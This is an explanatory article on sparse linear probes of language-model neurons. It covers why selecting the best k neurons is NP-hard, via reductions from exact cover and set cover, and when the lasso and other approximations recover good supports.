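# Sparse linear probes: why finding the best neurons is computationally hard, and when lasso and other approximations find them

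## What is a sparse linear probe, and what is it meant to find?

A sparse linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input from the activity of only a few of the network's units. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, fit such probes mostly to language models. The property might be whether a passage is in French, whether a word is a verb, or whether a name belongs to an athlete. If five units out of ten thousand are enough to predict it, those five are a natural place to look for the network's representation of it. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), neuroscientists used linear decoders to study what information populations of brain cells carry, and machine-learning researchers later adapted the idea to artificial networks.

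### Neurons, labels and the probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds its output to that vector, and the running sum is known as the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. The other layers, multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each token separately: an MLP multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. Leaving out a normalising step, the middle of this process is

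$$a = \sigma(W h + c),$$

where $W$ and $c$ are learned weights. Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the study from which much of the current practice of sparse probing comes, reserve the word "neuron" for these units. The seven models they examined, from the Pythia family, have between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons, and the largest has 16,384 in every layer.

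A probe also needs examples with known labels. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect two-word compounds such as "social security". For each compound, they collected 2,000 short sequences ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in a different word followed by its second word. They recorded the activations at the last token of each sequence. These recordings form an activation matrix $X$, with one row per example and one column per neuron, and the labels form a list $y$.

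The choice of negative examples strongly affects which neurons a probe finds. A probe for "is a politician" trained only on people's names cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general. If the negative examples are random words instead, the probe may find a neuron for people. A probe also cannot find a property that nobody has labeled, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of probing, treats as an inherent limit of the method.

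Given the matrix and the labels, a linear probe computes a score $w^\top x_i + b$ for example $i$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. An ordinary, dense probe may give every neuron a non-zero weight. A k-sparse probe may use at most $k$ of them. In symbols, the task is

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\; w^\top x_i + b\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w\|_0 \le k,$$

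where $n$ is the number of examples and $\|w\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $w$. For a numerical property, such as a person's year of birth, $\ell$ is usually the squared loss, $(y_i - w^\top x_i - b)^2$. For a yes-or-no property, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the usual choice is the logistic loss, $\log\big(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i + b)}\big)$, which is close to zero when the score has the right sign and is large, and which grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way.

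A probe's support is the set of neurons with non-zero weights. Finding the support of at most $k$ neurons that gives the lowest loss is called best-subset selection. Fitting the weights for a fixed support is routine. The difficulty is the number of possible supports, since a layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 730 billion sets of three.

### Why limit the number of neurons?

The most obvious reason to use a sparse probe is to locate information within a layer. A dense probe that detects French shows that the information is somewhere in the layer, while a probe with $k = 1$ identifies a specific neuron, which a researcher can then inspect on other text or switch off.

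Limiting $k$ also addresses an old worry about probing, that the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading off something the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which a probe can predict only by memorising it. On representations from the language model ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe did about as well on the real tags, at 97.2%, but reached only 71.2% on the random ones, so it memorised less, though still a lot. A k-sparse probe has just $k$ weights and a constant, so it can memorise far less. However, some of the 730 billion triples of neurons will fit a small dataset by luck, and only examples kept out of the search can reveal which ones.

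Plotting a probe's performance against $k$ indicates how concentrated a representation is. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that activate almost exclusively on French text, or on code in the language Go. By contrast, probes that had to tell true from false factual statements did poorly with few neurons and kept improving up to about $k = 1{,}024$, where they reached 90% accuracy. Intermediate curves are harder to interpret. A feature such as "living female soccer player" might need three neurons only because the network has one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer.

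### Why sparsity needs a meaningful basis

Counting non-zero weights makes sense only if the individual columns of $X$ mean something. If we rotate every activation vector $x$ to $Qx$, where $Q$ is a rotation matrix, and rotate the weights $w$ to $Qw$, every prediction stays the same because $(Qw)^\top(Qx) = w^\top x$. A dense probe therefore performs equally well after the rotation, but the number of non-zero weights can change. In two dimensions, rotating the 1-sparse weight vector $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$, which uses both coordinates. A property can therefore be sparse in one coordinate system and dense in another, so the result of a sparse probe depends on which one the researcher uses.

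In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it would yield a different network. This is a reason to prefer the neurons over other choices of coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with single neurons without guaranteeing that they do. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so one could in principle rotate it, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and have a model that behaves identically.

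The evidence mostly supports this distinction. When Gurnee and colleagues mixed the neurons of early layers with a random matrix, the best resulting coordinates detected compound words less well than the best original neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues searched for small sets of units sufficient to reproduce a model's subject-verb agreement. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, after the second matrix. The researchers suspect that the privileged basis is the cause of the difference.

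Residual-stream coordinates are not quite arbitrary either. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the coordinates of 12 models with random rotations of them. Matching each coordinate of one model to its best counterpart in another gave an average correlation of 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The gap is small, but the correlation was higher in the original coordinates for every pair of models. Dense probes for linguistic properties also put more of their weight on a few coordinates before rotation than after. Yet a rotation optimised for the purpose did far better than the original coordinates, so there is some justification for using a sparse probe on the residual stream, but less than for using one on MLP neurons.

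This matters because many authors use "neuron" for any coordinate of a hidden state. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, point out both usages and adopt the broader one, using "neurons" for 9,216 coordinates of the layer outputs of BERT, an older language model.

### Superposition

Even in a privileged basis, each feature need not have its own neuron. A network may benefit from representing many more features than it has neurons, which it can do through superposition, where features are represented as overlapping directions. In the smallest case that Elhage and colleagues trained, a network had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This overlap causes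 interference, because one active feature also registers as weak activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time.

As a result, neurons can become polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons which separated a compound word almost perfectly in the probing data also activated on a huge variety of other phrases in ordinary text. They show three neurons from the same layer that activate on "social security" and mostly don't activate when only one of the two words appears. Each also activates on many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of their activations, however, separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

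Suppose, for simplicity, that each of three neurons has activation 1 on its own list of a hundred phrases and 0 elsewhere. "Social security" is on all three lists, and no other phrase is on more than one. A token can complete only one two-word phrase at a time, so activations for different phrases never add together. The sum of the three activations is therefore 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, and a threshold of 2 separates them. A sparse probe should return these three neurons, even though none of them responds only to "social security".

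### Three different goals

People fit sparse probes with at least three aims in mind, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

- **Prediction.** The probe should label new examples correctly. Anyone with held-out data can check this directly.
- **Support recovery.** The probe should select exactly the relevant neurons. In the statistical version, the label depends on the activations only through some set $S^*$, plus noise, and the probe's support should equal $S^*$. For a real network nobody knows $S^*$, or even whether a small one exists.
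- **Use.** The selected neurons should be ones through which the network itself makes use of the property, so that changing their activations changes its output in the corresponding way.

A probe can achieve the first and miss the other two. Suppose half the names in a dataset belong to athletes, of whom half play baseball and half play soccer. Neuron 1 is active on exactly the baseball players and neuron 2 on exactly the soccer players, and the network relies on these two neurons to answer questions about a person's job. Neuron 3 responds to the word "season" earlier in the text, which in this dataset happens to precede 98% of the athletes' names and none of the others. With $k = 1$, neuron 1 or neuron 2 gives 75% accuracy and neuron 3 gives 99%, so the best 1-sparse probe uses neuron 3. It predicts well, but its support contains neither relevant neuron, and switching neuron 3 off would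 not change the network's answers about jobs. With $k = 2$, an exhaustive search would find neurons 1 and 2, which together give 100% accuracy, but a method that adds neurons one at a time would pick neuron 3 first and keep it.

Real cases are usually less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, probed MLP neurons for 1,500 two-word phrases. The probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 98.8% of the time on average, yet the text that activated a selected neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. These neurons are therefore not dedicated detectors, but they may still be the right ones, because the three "social security" neurons might well fail the same check.

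It is better established that a network can contain information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, because accuracy fell to about 60% when the starting vectors were random.

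Even when a network uses a property, the most accurate probe for it can identify the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a small transformer for which the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. A least-squares probe had about a fortieth of the prediction error of a probe with a penalty on large weights. But shifting activations along the least-squares probe's directions produced about 110 times as much error in the network's output as shifting them along the penalized probe's directions. Their probes were dense, so the result concerns directions rather than choices of neurons, but nothing in fitting a sparse probe only for accuracy prevents the same failure.

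Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, warn that accuracy can be a misleading way to judge a selection. In some of their tests, accuracy depended more on the type of classifier than on which coordinates were selected. One type did better with random coordinates, or even with those ranked least relevant, than another type did with the coordinates it ranked highest.

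### The methods in outline

Best-subset selection is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Most methods therefore approximate the best subset.

- The lasso replaces the limit on the number of non-zero weights with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, an easier problem (a relaxation) whose solutions still set many weights to exactly zero.
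- Rankings score every neuron on its own, for example by the gap between its average activation on positive and on negative examples, and keep the top $k$.
- Forward selection starts with no neurons and adds, at each step, the one that most improves the current probe.
- Adaptive thresholding works from the other end, repeatedly dropping the neurons with the smallest weights and refitting the probe on the rest.
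- Exact solvers look for the best subset together with a proof that no other is better, usually after a ranking has cut the candidates to a shortlist, which in the experiments of Gurnee and colleagues held 50 neurons.

All of these procedures can also be applied to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained dictionary that represents the activations using a few active features out of many.

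## Why is choosing the best k neurons NP-hard?

One layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed, has 16,384 neurons, so there are $\binom{16384}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of them. When $k$ is small, each extra neuron multiplies this number by thousands. The times below assume a computer that fits and scores a million probes per second, an optimistic speed for datasets with thousands of examples.

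| Neurons in the probe | Possible supports | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 0.02 seconds |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 8 days |
| 4 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 95 years |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁵ years |

Trying every support is therefore hopeless beyond three or four neurons. But a cleverer method might find the best support without trying them all.

### Why a large count proves little

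A hundred names have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, yet a computer puts them in alphabetical order almost instantly. Gilbert, in *Algorithms for sparse analysis*, gives a case where choosing columns is just as easy. Suppose the columns $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of the activation matrix are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. With no constant term, the squared error of the best probe with support $S$ is then

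$$\|y\|^2 - \sum_{j \in S} (x_j^\top y)^2 .$$

Each neuron removes a fixed amount of error, regardless of which other neurons are in the support. The best $k$ neurons are therefore the $k$ with the largest values of $|x_j^\top y|$, and finding them takes 16,384 inner products and a sort. The search is easy even though there are as many possible supports as before.

Real activations rule this case out. The datasets that Gurnee and colleagues built for compound words have 10,000 rows each, and at most 10,000 non-zero columns of that length can be mutually perpendicular. When columns overlap, how useful a neuron is depends on which others are in the support. In the extreme case where two columns are identical, either may be useful, but using both is no better than using one.

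This explains why a simple ranking can fail. The claim that every fast method must fail is much stronger and needs a different kind of argument.

### What "NP-hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The question "Do some $k$ of these columns fit the target exactly?" is in NP because we can check any proposed set of $k$ columns in polynomial time by solving a system of linear equations.

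A problem in NP is NP-complete if an efficient procedure can translate every other problem in NP into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore solve all of NP, and P would equal NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Van Horn (1994), in *Learning as Optimization*, defines a problem as NP-hard if any polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for an NP-complete problem. This definition covers problems that ask for the best answer instead of a yes or no, such as best-subset selection.

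To prove that neuron selection is NP-hard, one takes a problem known to be NP-complete and translates every case of it into a case of neuron selection. This translation is called a reduction, although Gilbert warns that it doesn't make anything simpler. It shows that someone who could always select the best neurons could also solve the NP-complete problem. Translating neuron selection into a hard problem instead would not show that neuron selection is hard, since easy problems can also be translated into hard ones.

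### The reduction from exact cover

Proofs of hardness usually start from a problem called exact cover by 3-sets. Given $m$ elements, where $m$ is a multiple of 3, and a list of triples of those elements, the problem is to decide whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. According to *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025), this problem appears in Richard Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems.

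To turn the puzzle into a probing problem, make one row for each element and one column for each triple $T_j$, and set

$$X_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if element } i \text{ is in } T_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad y = (1, 1, \dots, 1)^\top, \qquad k = \frac{m}{3}.$$

In probing terms, each neuron is active on exactly three examples, and the probe must output 1 on every example. We leave out the constant term for now. We claim that the puzzle has a solution if and only if some $k$-sparse probe fits $y$ exactly.

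If a partition exists, giving the columns of its $m/3$ triples weight 1 and all other columns weight 0 leaves exactly one selected 1 in each row, so every prediction equals 1.

For the other direction, suppose that some weights with at most $m/3$ non-zero entries fit $y$ exactly.

1. Every row must contain a 1 in at least one selected column. Otherwise the prediction for that row would be 0, whatever the weights.
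2. Each column has only three 1s, so $m/3$ columns can reach at most $m$ rows.
3. They must reach all $m$ rows, so there must be exactly $m/3$ of them and no two can share a row.

The selected triples are therefore disjoint and contain every element, so they form a partition. This holds even though the weights may be any real numbers, including negative ones.

Take six elements and the triples {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {2,3,4} and {3,4,5}, in that order. Then $k = 2$ and

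$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 1&0&1&1\\ 0&1&1&1\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\1\\1\\1\\1\\1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If two triples share $c$ elements, the best weight for both columns is $3/(3+c)$, and the squared error is $6 - 18/(3+c)$. The triples {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} share no elements, so they fit exactly. Pairing {1,2,3} with {3,4,5}, or {4,5,6} with {2,3,4}, leaves an error of 1.5, because the triples in each pair share one element. In the other three pairs, the triples share two elements, and the error is 2.4.

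On its own, each of the four columns has a best weight of 1 and an error of 3, so a method that scores neurons one at a time gives all four the same score. The columns tie in this way in every matrix built like this one, however large, so the right choice depends entirely on how they overlap.

The limit on $k$ makes the problem hard. Suppose there are twelve elements in three groups of four, and the list contains every triple that lies inside a group. No partition exists, because a group of four can't be split into triples. Yet giving all twelve columns a weight of 1/3 fits $y$ exactly, because each element is in three triples. Without a limit on the number of columns, finding an exact fit is ordinary linear algebra. An exact fit requires a partition only when the probe can use at most four columns.

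If the probe has a constant term, the proof needs one more example, because otherwise the constant alone could output 1 everywhere. Adding an example where every neuron and the target are 0 forces the constant to be 0 in any exact fit, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

Building the matrix takes time proportional to its size. A polynomial-time algorithm for best-subset selection would therefore let us solve exact cover in polynomial time by building the matrix, finding the best $k$ columns, and checking whether the error is zero.

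### Versions of the theorem

The construction goes back to *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995), which fixes an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and seeks the weights with the fewest non-zero entries for which $\|Xw - y\| \le \epsilon$. Garey and Johnson had already listed the zero-tolerance case as NP-hard in 1979. *Adaptive greedy approximations* (Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda, 1997) proved NP-hardness for the version closest to probing, which fixes the number of columns and minimises the error. That proof also reduces from exact cover.

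Many practitioners add a penalty $\lambda$ for each non-zero weight instead of fixing $k$. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, found gaps in earlier proofs that this penalised version is hard, and gave a new proof for $0 < \lambda < 3$. Using one fewer column than a partition needs reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, but it leaves at least three rows uncovered. Each uncovered row adds a squared error of 1, so the error increases by more than the penalty falls. The limit of 3 depends only on the scale of the target. If every target value is 10 instead of 1, each uncovered row adds 100, and the same argument works for any positive $\lambda$ below 300.

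Nguyen and colleagues also show that requiring non-negative weights doesn't make any of these problems easier, since the partition's weights are all 0 or 1. A researcher who wants only neurons that count in favour of a property therefore faces the same difficulty.

### Allowing extra neurons and some error

A researcher might accept 20 neurons where 10 would do, along with a slightly worse fit. The exact-cover proof shows little about whether an efficient algorithm could find such an approximate solution. When no partition exists, any $m/3$ columns leave at least one row uncovered, so the squared error is at least 1. An algorithm that guaranteed an error below 1 with $m/3$ columns whenever a partition exists would therefore still solve the exact-cover problem. But the proof doesn't rule out efficient algorithms that allow larger errors or select more columns.

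Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, relaxed both requirements at once. In their problem, the matrix $B$ has $m$ rows, $p$ columns and only 0s and 1s as entries, and the algorithm knows that some $k$ columns fit a target of all ones exactly. It may return up to $k \cdot g(p)$ columns, where $g$ is some growing function of the number of columns, and leave a squared error of up to $h(m,p)$. The simplest of their theorems says that the problem stays hard for

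$$g(p) = (1-\delta)\ln p, \qquad h(m,p) = m^{1-\delta},$$

for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For scale, $\ln 16{,}384$ is about 9.7.

Their proof starts from set cover, which asks for the smallest number of sets whose union contains every element, with overlaps allowed. It relies on an earlier result by Uriel Feige, who showed how to turn a logical formula into a set-cover problem with a known number $k$ and a large gap:

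- If some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, then $k$ disjoint sets cover everything.
- If no assignment does, then even $k(1-\delta)\ln p$ sets fail to cover everything.

Deciding which of these holds is the satisfiability problem, known as SAT, which is NP-complete.

As in the exact-cover reduction, each set becomes a column and each element a row. If the formula is satisfiable, the $k$ disjoint columns add up to a vector of ones. If it isn't, any $k(1-\delta)\ln p$ columns leave at least one row all zeros, so the prediction for that row is 0 and the squared error is at least 1. This already shows that allowing this many columns doesn't help an algorithm that must fit exactly.

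To handle algorithms that are allowed some error, Foster and colleagues stack $r$ copies of the matrix on top of one another, giving $M = rm$ rows. An uncovered row now appears $r$ times, so it adds at least $r$ to the error, while the algorithm may leave an error of at most $M^{1-\delta} = (rm)^{1-\delta}$. The error from one uncovered row exceeds this limit when $r > m^{1/\delta - 1}$. For example, 1,001 copies are enough when $\delta = 1/2$ and $m$ is 1,000. The stacked matrix then has 1,001,000 rows, so the limit is the square root of that number, about 1,000.5, and an uncovered row adds at least 1,001.

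An algorithm for the relaxed problem would therefore decide satisfiability. We run it on the stacked matrix for as long as it would need on a valid input. The formula is satisfiable if the algorithm returns few enough columns with a small enough error within that time, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

The stronger theorems replace Feige's construction with one designed for linear combinations, and they need stronger assumptions.

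| Columns permitted | Squared error permitted | Assumption under which no efficient algorithm exists |
|---|---|---|
| $k(1-\delta)\ln p$ | $m^{1-\delta}$ | SAT has no algorithm that runs in time $n^{O(\log\log n)}$. Combining Feige's construction with a later result by Dinur and Steurer makes P ≠ NP enough. |
| $k \cdot 2^{(\log p)^{1-\delta}}$ | $p^{C_1} m^{1-C_2}$ | Randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, $n^{\text{polylog}(n)}$. |
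| $k \cdot p^{c}$ for some $c > 0$ | $p^{C_1} m^{1-C_2}$ | Randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and the "biregular" projection games conjecture holds. |

Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are any positive constants. The factor $2^{(\log p)^{1-\delta}}$ grows faster than any power of $\log p$ but more slowly than any power of $p$. The result in the last row assumes a slightly strengthened form of the projection games conjecture, which concerns proofs that a randomised verifier can check by reading only small parts of them. Under the assumptions in the second and third rows, Foster and colleagues prove the same limits when the target contains random noise and the algorithm must come close to the noiseless values.

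The permitted error is small relative to the data, even when the total is large. A probe that always outputs 0 has a squared error of $m$, or 1 per row. In the first theorem, the permitted error per row is $m^{-\delta}$, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rows grows. Copying every example $r$ times raises the total error without changing the average. None of the three theorems rules out an algorithm that uses somewhat more than $k$ neurons and always keeps the squared error within, say, 5% of the target's total squared size, which would be accurate enough for many probing studies.

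*Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (Price, Silwal and Zhou, 2022) proves a related result that assumes only P ≠ NP. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within any given factor of the best $k$-sparse loss, even if it can use any constant multiple of $k$ columns. This result is narrower than it sounds because the best loss in the hard cases is zero, so meeting the guarantee requires a perfect fit. The theorem covers squared error and many other losses that are zero for a perfect fit and positive otherwise. The logistic loss is never exactly zero, so classification needs a separate argument.

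### Separating two classes

The problem is still hard for probes that predict a yes-or-no label, as most sparse probes do, even though their scores only need the right sign and don't have to match a target value. Van Horn and Martinez (1994) showed in *The minimum feature set problem* that it is NP-hard to find the fewest inputs a linear classifier needs to label every training example correctly.

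The proof in Van Horn's dissertation also starts from set cover. Each element becomes a positive example, each set becomes a neuron, and a neuron is active at 1 on the elements of its set. There is one further example, with a negative label, on which every neuron is 0. (Swapping the two labels makes no difference.)

On the negative example the score is just the constant $b$, so $b$ must be below zero. On a positive example $i$, the weights of the active neurons must then add up to more than $-b$, which is a positive number:

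$$\sum_{j:\, i \in T_j} w_j > -b > 0.$$

So at least one neuron active on that example must have a positive weight. Since this holds for every element, the sets with positive weights form a cover. Conversely, any cover gives a working classifier with a weight of 1 on each of its sets and $b = -0.5$. The smallest number of neurons that separates the classes therefore equals the size of the smallest cover.

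In the earlier example with four triples, choosing the neurons for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} gives every positive example a score of 0.5 and the negative example a score of −0.5. If we choose {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} instead, both neurons are inactive on element 6, just as they are on the negative example, so no weights can give those two examples different scores.

Because the number of neurons equals the number of sets, every known limit on approximating set cover carries over. Van Horn concludes that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a support whose size is within any constant factor of the smallest. Amaldi and Kann (1995) reached the same conclusion in *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems*, where they studied the problem of finding solutions with the fewest non-zero variables to systems of equations, strict and non-strict inequalities,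 and "not equal" conditions. Separating two classes means solving a system of strict inequalities, one for each example. Their result disproved a conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm could design linear classifiers with close to the minimum number of features.

These theorems concern perfect separation, whereas a sparse probe usually minimises the average logistic loss for a given $k$. If some $k$ neurons separate the classes, scaling up their weights and the constant brings the loss as close to zero as desired. If no $k$ neurons do, every $k$-sparse probe gives at least one of the $n$ examples a score of zero or of the wrong sign. That example has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so the average is at least $(\log 2)/n$. An algorithm that could reliably get within less than $(\log 2)/n$ of the lowest possible loss would therefore determine whether any $k$ neurons separate the classes,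 so $k$-sparse logistic regression is also NP-hard.

*Learning Sparse Classifiers* (2020) calls the problem NP-hard for losses such as the logistic, but it cites a theorem by Natarajan that is about squared error. *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (2015) covers logistic regression directly, and shows that even a rough approximation to the best solution is NP-hard to find when the penalty rises ever more slowly as a weight grows. The theorem doesn't apply to the lasso, whose penalty rises in proportion to the size of the weight, and this is one reason the lasso is popular.

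Van Horn also shows that when no probe classifies every example correctly, finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, even with no limit on the number of neurons. Probing methods avoid this problem by minimising the logistic or squared loss instead, which makes the weights easy to fit once the neurons are chosen, but choosing the neurons is still hard.

### When k is small

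All of these results treat $k$ as part of the input, so it can grow with the problem. In the exact-cover reduction, $k$ is a third of the number of rows, so 30 rows require 10 columns and 300 rows require 100.

For $k = 1$ the problem is easy, because we can fit one probe for each of the 16,384 neurons and keep the best. For any other fixed $k$, trying every set of $k$ neurons out of $d$ takes on the order of $d^k$ fits, each of which takes polynomial time. Finding the best three neurons, or the best eight, is therefore a polynomial-time problem, although the table at the start of this section shows that exhaustive search is still impractical. Price and colleagues list lower bounds on the exponent, which rest on conjectures other than P ≠ NP.

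The problem can also be easy when there are few linearly independent examples, though only for some losses. If the activation matrix has rank $r$, meaning that only $r$ of its columns are linearly independent, least squares never needs more than $r$ neurons to do as well as it does with all of them, so for a fixed $r$, an exhaustive search over sets of up to $r$ neurons takes polynomial time. This approach no longer works with a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights and is common in probing. *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that the penalised problem is NP-hard even at rank 2.

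That proof starts from the problem of deciding whether exactly $k$ of the positive integers $a_1, a_2, \dots$ add up to $T$. Each integer $a_i$ becomes a column with entries $a_i$ and $2T/k - a_i$, and the target is $(1, 1)$. The sum of $k$ such columns points in the direction of the target only when its two entries are equal, which happens only when the chosen integers add up to $T$. Without the penalty, two columns would usually be enough to fit both rows. The penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over many columns, so it matters which $k$ the probe uses.

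NP-hardness also describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method must fail on some matrix and target, but Gilbert notes that matrices in practice are far from arbitrary. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) describes Natarajan's matrix as chosen by an adversary who knows the algorithm in advance. *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (2026) adds that neither Natarajan's theorem nor those of Foster and colleagues tie the difficulty to how nearly redundant the columns are, a property that one can at least try to measure in a real network.

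## Does worst-case hardness apply to real activations?

The hardness proofs allow an adversary to choose the activation matrix. A researcher fitting a probe instead has one matrix, recorded from a network that nobody designed to make the search hard. The difficulty of finding the best neurons in that matrix depends on how nearly redundant its columns are and which columns matter for the property being probed.

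Most of what theorists know about these cases assumes that the target follows a sparse linear model:

$$y = Xw^* + \xi,$$

where $w^*$ has at most $k$ non-zero weights and $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The prediction error of an estimate $\hat w$ is $\frac{1}{n}\|X\hat w - Xw^*\|^2$, the average squared gap between its predictions and the noise-free target. Yes-or-no labels don't follow this model exactly, so the results apply more directly to probes fitted with squared loss than to logistic ones.

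### Redundant neurons and the lasso

If computing time is no object, the matrix hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues state that for every $X$, best-subset selection has a prediction error of at most about $\sigma^2 k \log d / n$, where $d$ is the number of neurons and "about" hides a constant factor. For the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, they keep only the $k$ largest weights and prove a bound of about

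$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 k\log d}{n}.$$

The new symbol $\gamma$ is the restricted eigenvalue of $X$, the largest number for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\|Xv\|^2 \ge \gamma\,\|v\|^2$$

holds for every roughly sparse vector $v$. Here "roughly sparse" means that some $k$ entries of $v$ make up at least a quarter of the sum of its absolute values. The columns are scaled so that $\gamma$ is at most 1. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, some sparse combination of neurons nearly cancels out, so two very different sparse probes can make almost the same predictions.

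Two similar neurons are enough to make $\gamma$ small. If two centered columns have a correlation of 0.99, giving them weights of 1 and −1 shows that $\gamma$ is at most 0.01. The lasso's error bound is then at least 10,000 times as large as the bound for best-subset selection. With five relevant neurons out of 16,384, 10,000 examples and $\sigma = 1$, the best-subset bound is about 0.005 and the lasso bound is at least about 49, ignoring constants. If the noise-free target has a mean square of 1, a probe that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so the lasso bound doesn't guarantee that the lasso does better than that probe.

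The error can be small even when the bound is large. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two identical columns, which make $\gamma$ zero although the duplicate doesn't affect how well a sparse probe can predict. They also mention a guarantee for the lasso that doesn't involve $\gamma$ but requires the true weights to have a limited total size. The guaranteed error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Foygel and Srebro had already constructed a matrix with two relevant columns on which the lasso does no better than this slower rate.

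### Matrices on which fast methods can't beat the lasso

Zhang and colleagues asked whether some other fast method could avoid the factor $1/\gamma^2$. They proved that on certain matrices none can, as long as the method must return a $k$-sparse probe. For any chosen polynomial limit on running time, they construct a matrix on which every method within that limit has, for some $w^*$, an error of at least about

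$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 k^{1-\delta}\log d}{n},$$

where $\delta$ can be any small positive number. This almost matches the lasso's bound. The construction works for values of $\gamma$ up to about 0.03, and the number of columns can be anything from $4k$ up to a polynomial in $k$.

Natarajan's matrix depends on the algorithm, whereas all of these methods fail on the same matrix. Because that matrix is fixed, a program could have useful facts about it built in. To rule this out, the proof assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP, namely that polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NP even with a short hint for each input size. The true weights are still the worst possible ones for the method, and we can infer little from one specially built matrix about which others are hard.

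Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, connect a much larger family of matrices to problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Their version of the lasso's bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\|X\hat w - Xw^*\|^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{\|\xi\|^2\, k^2}{\zeta^2\, n}.$$

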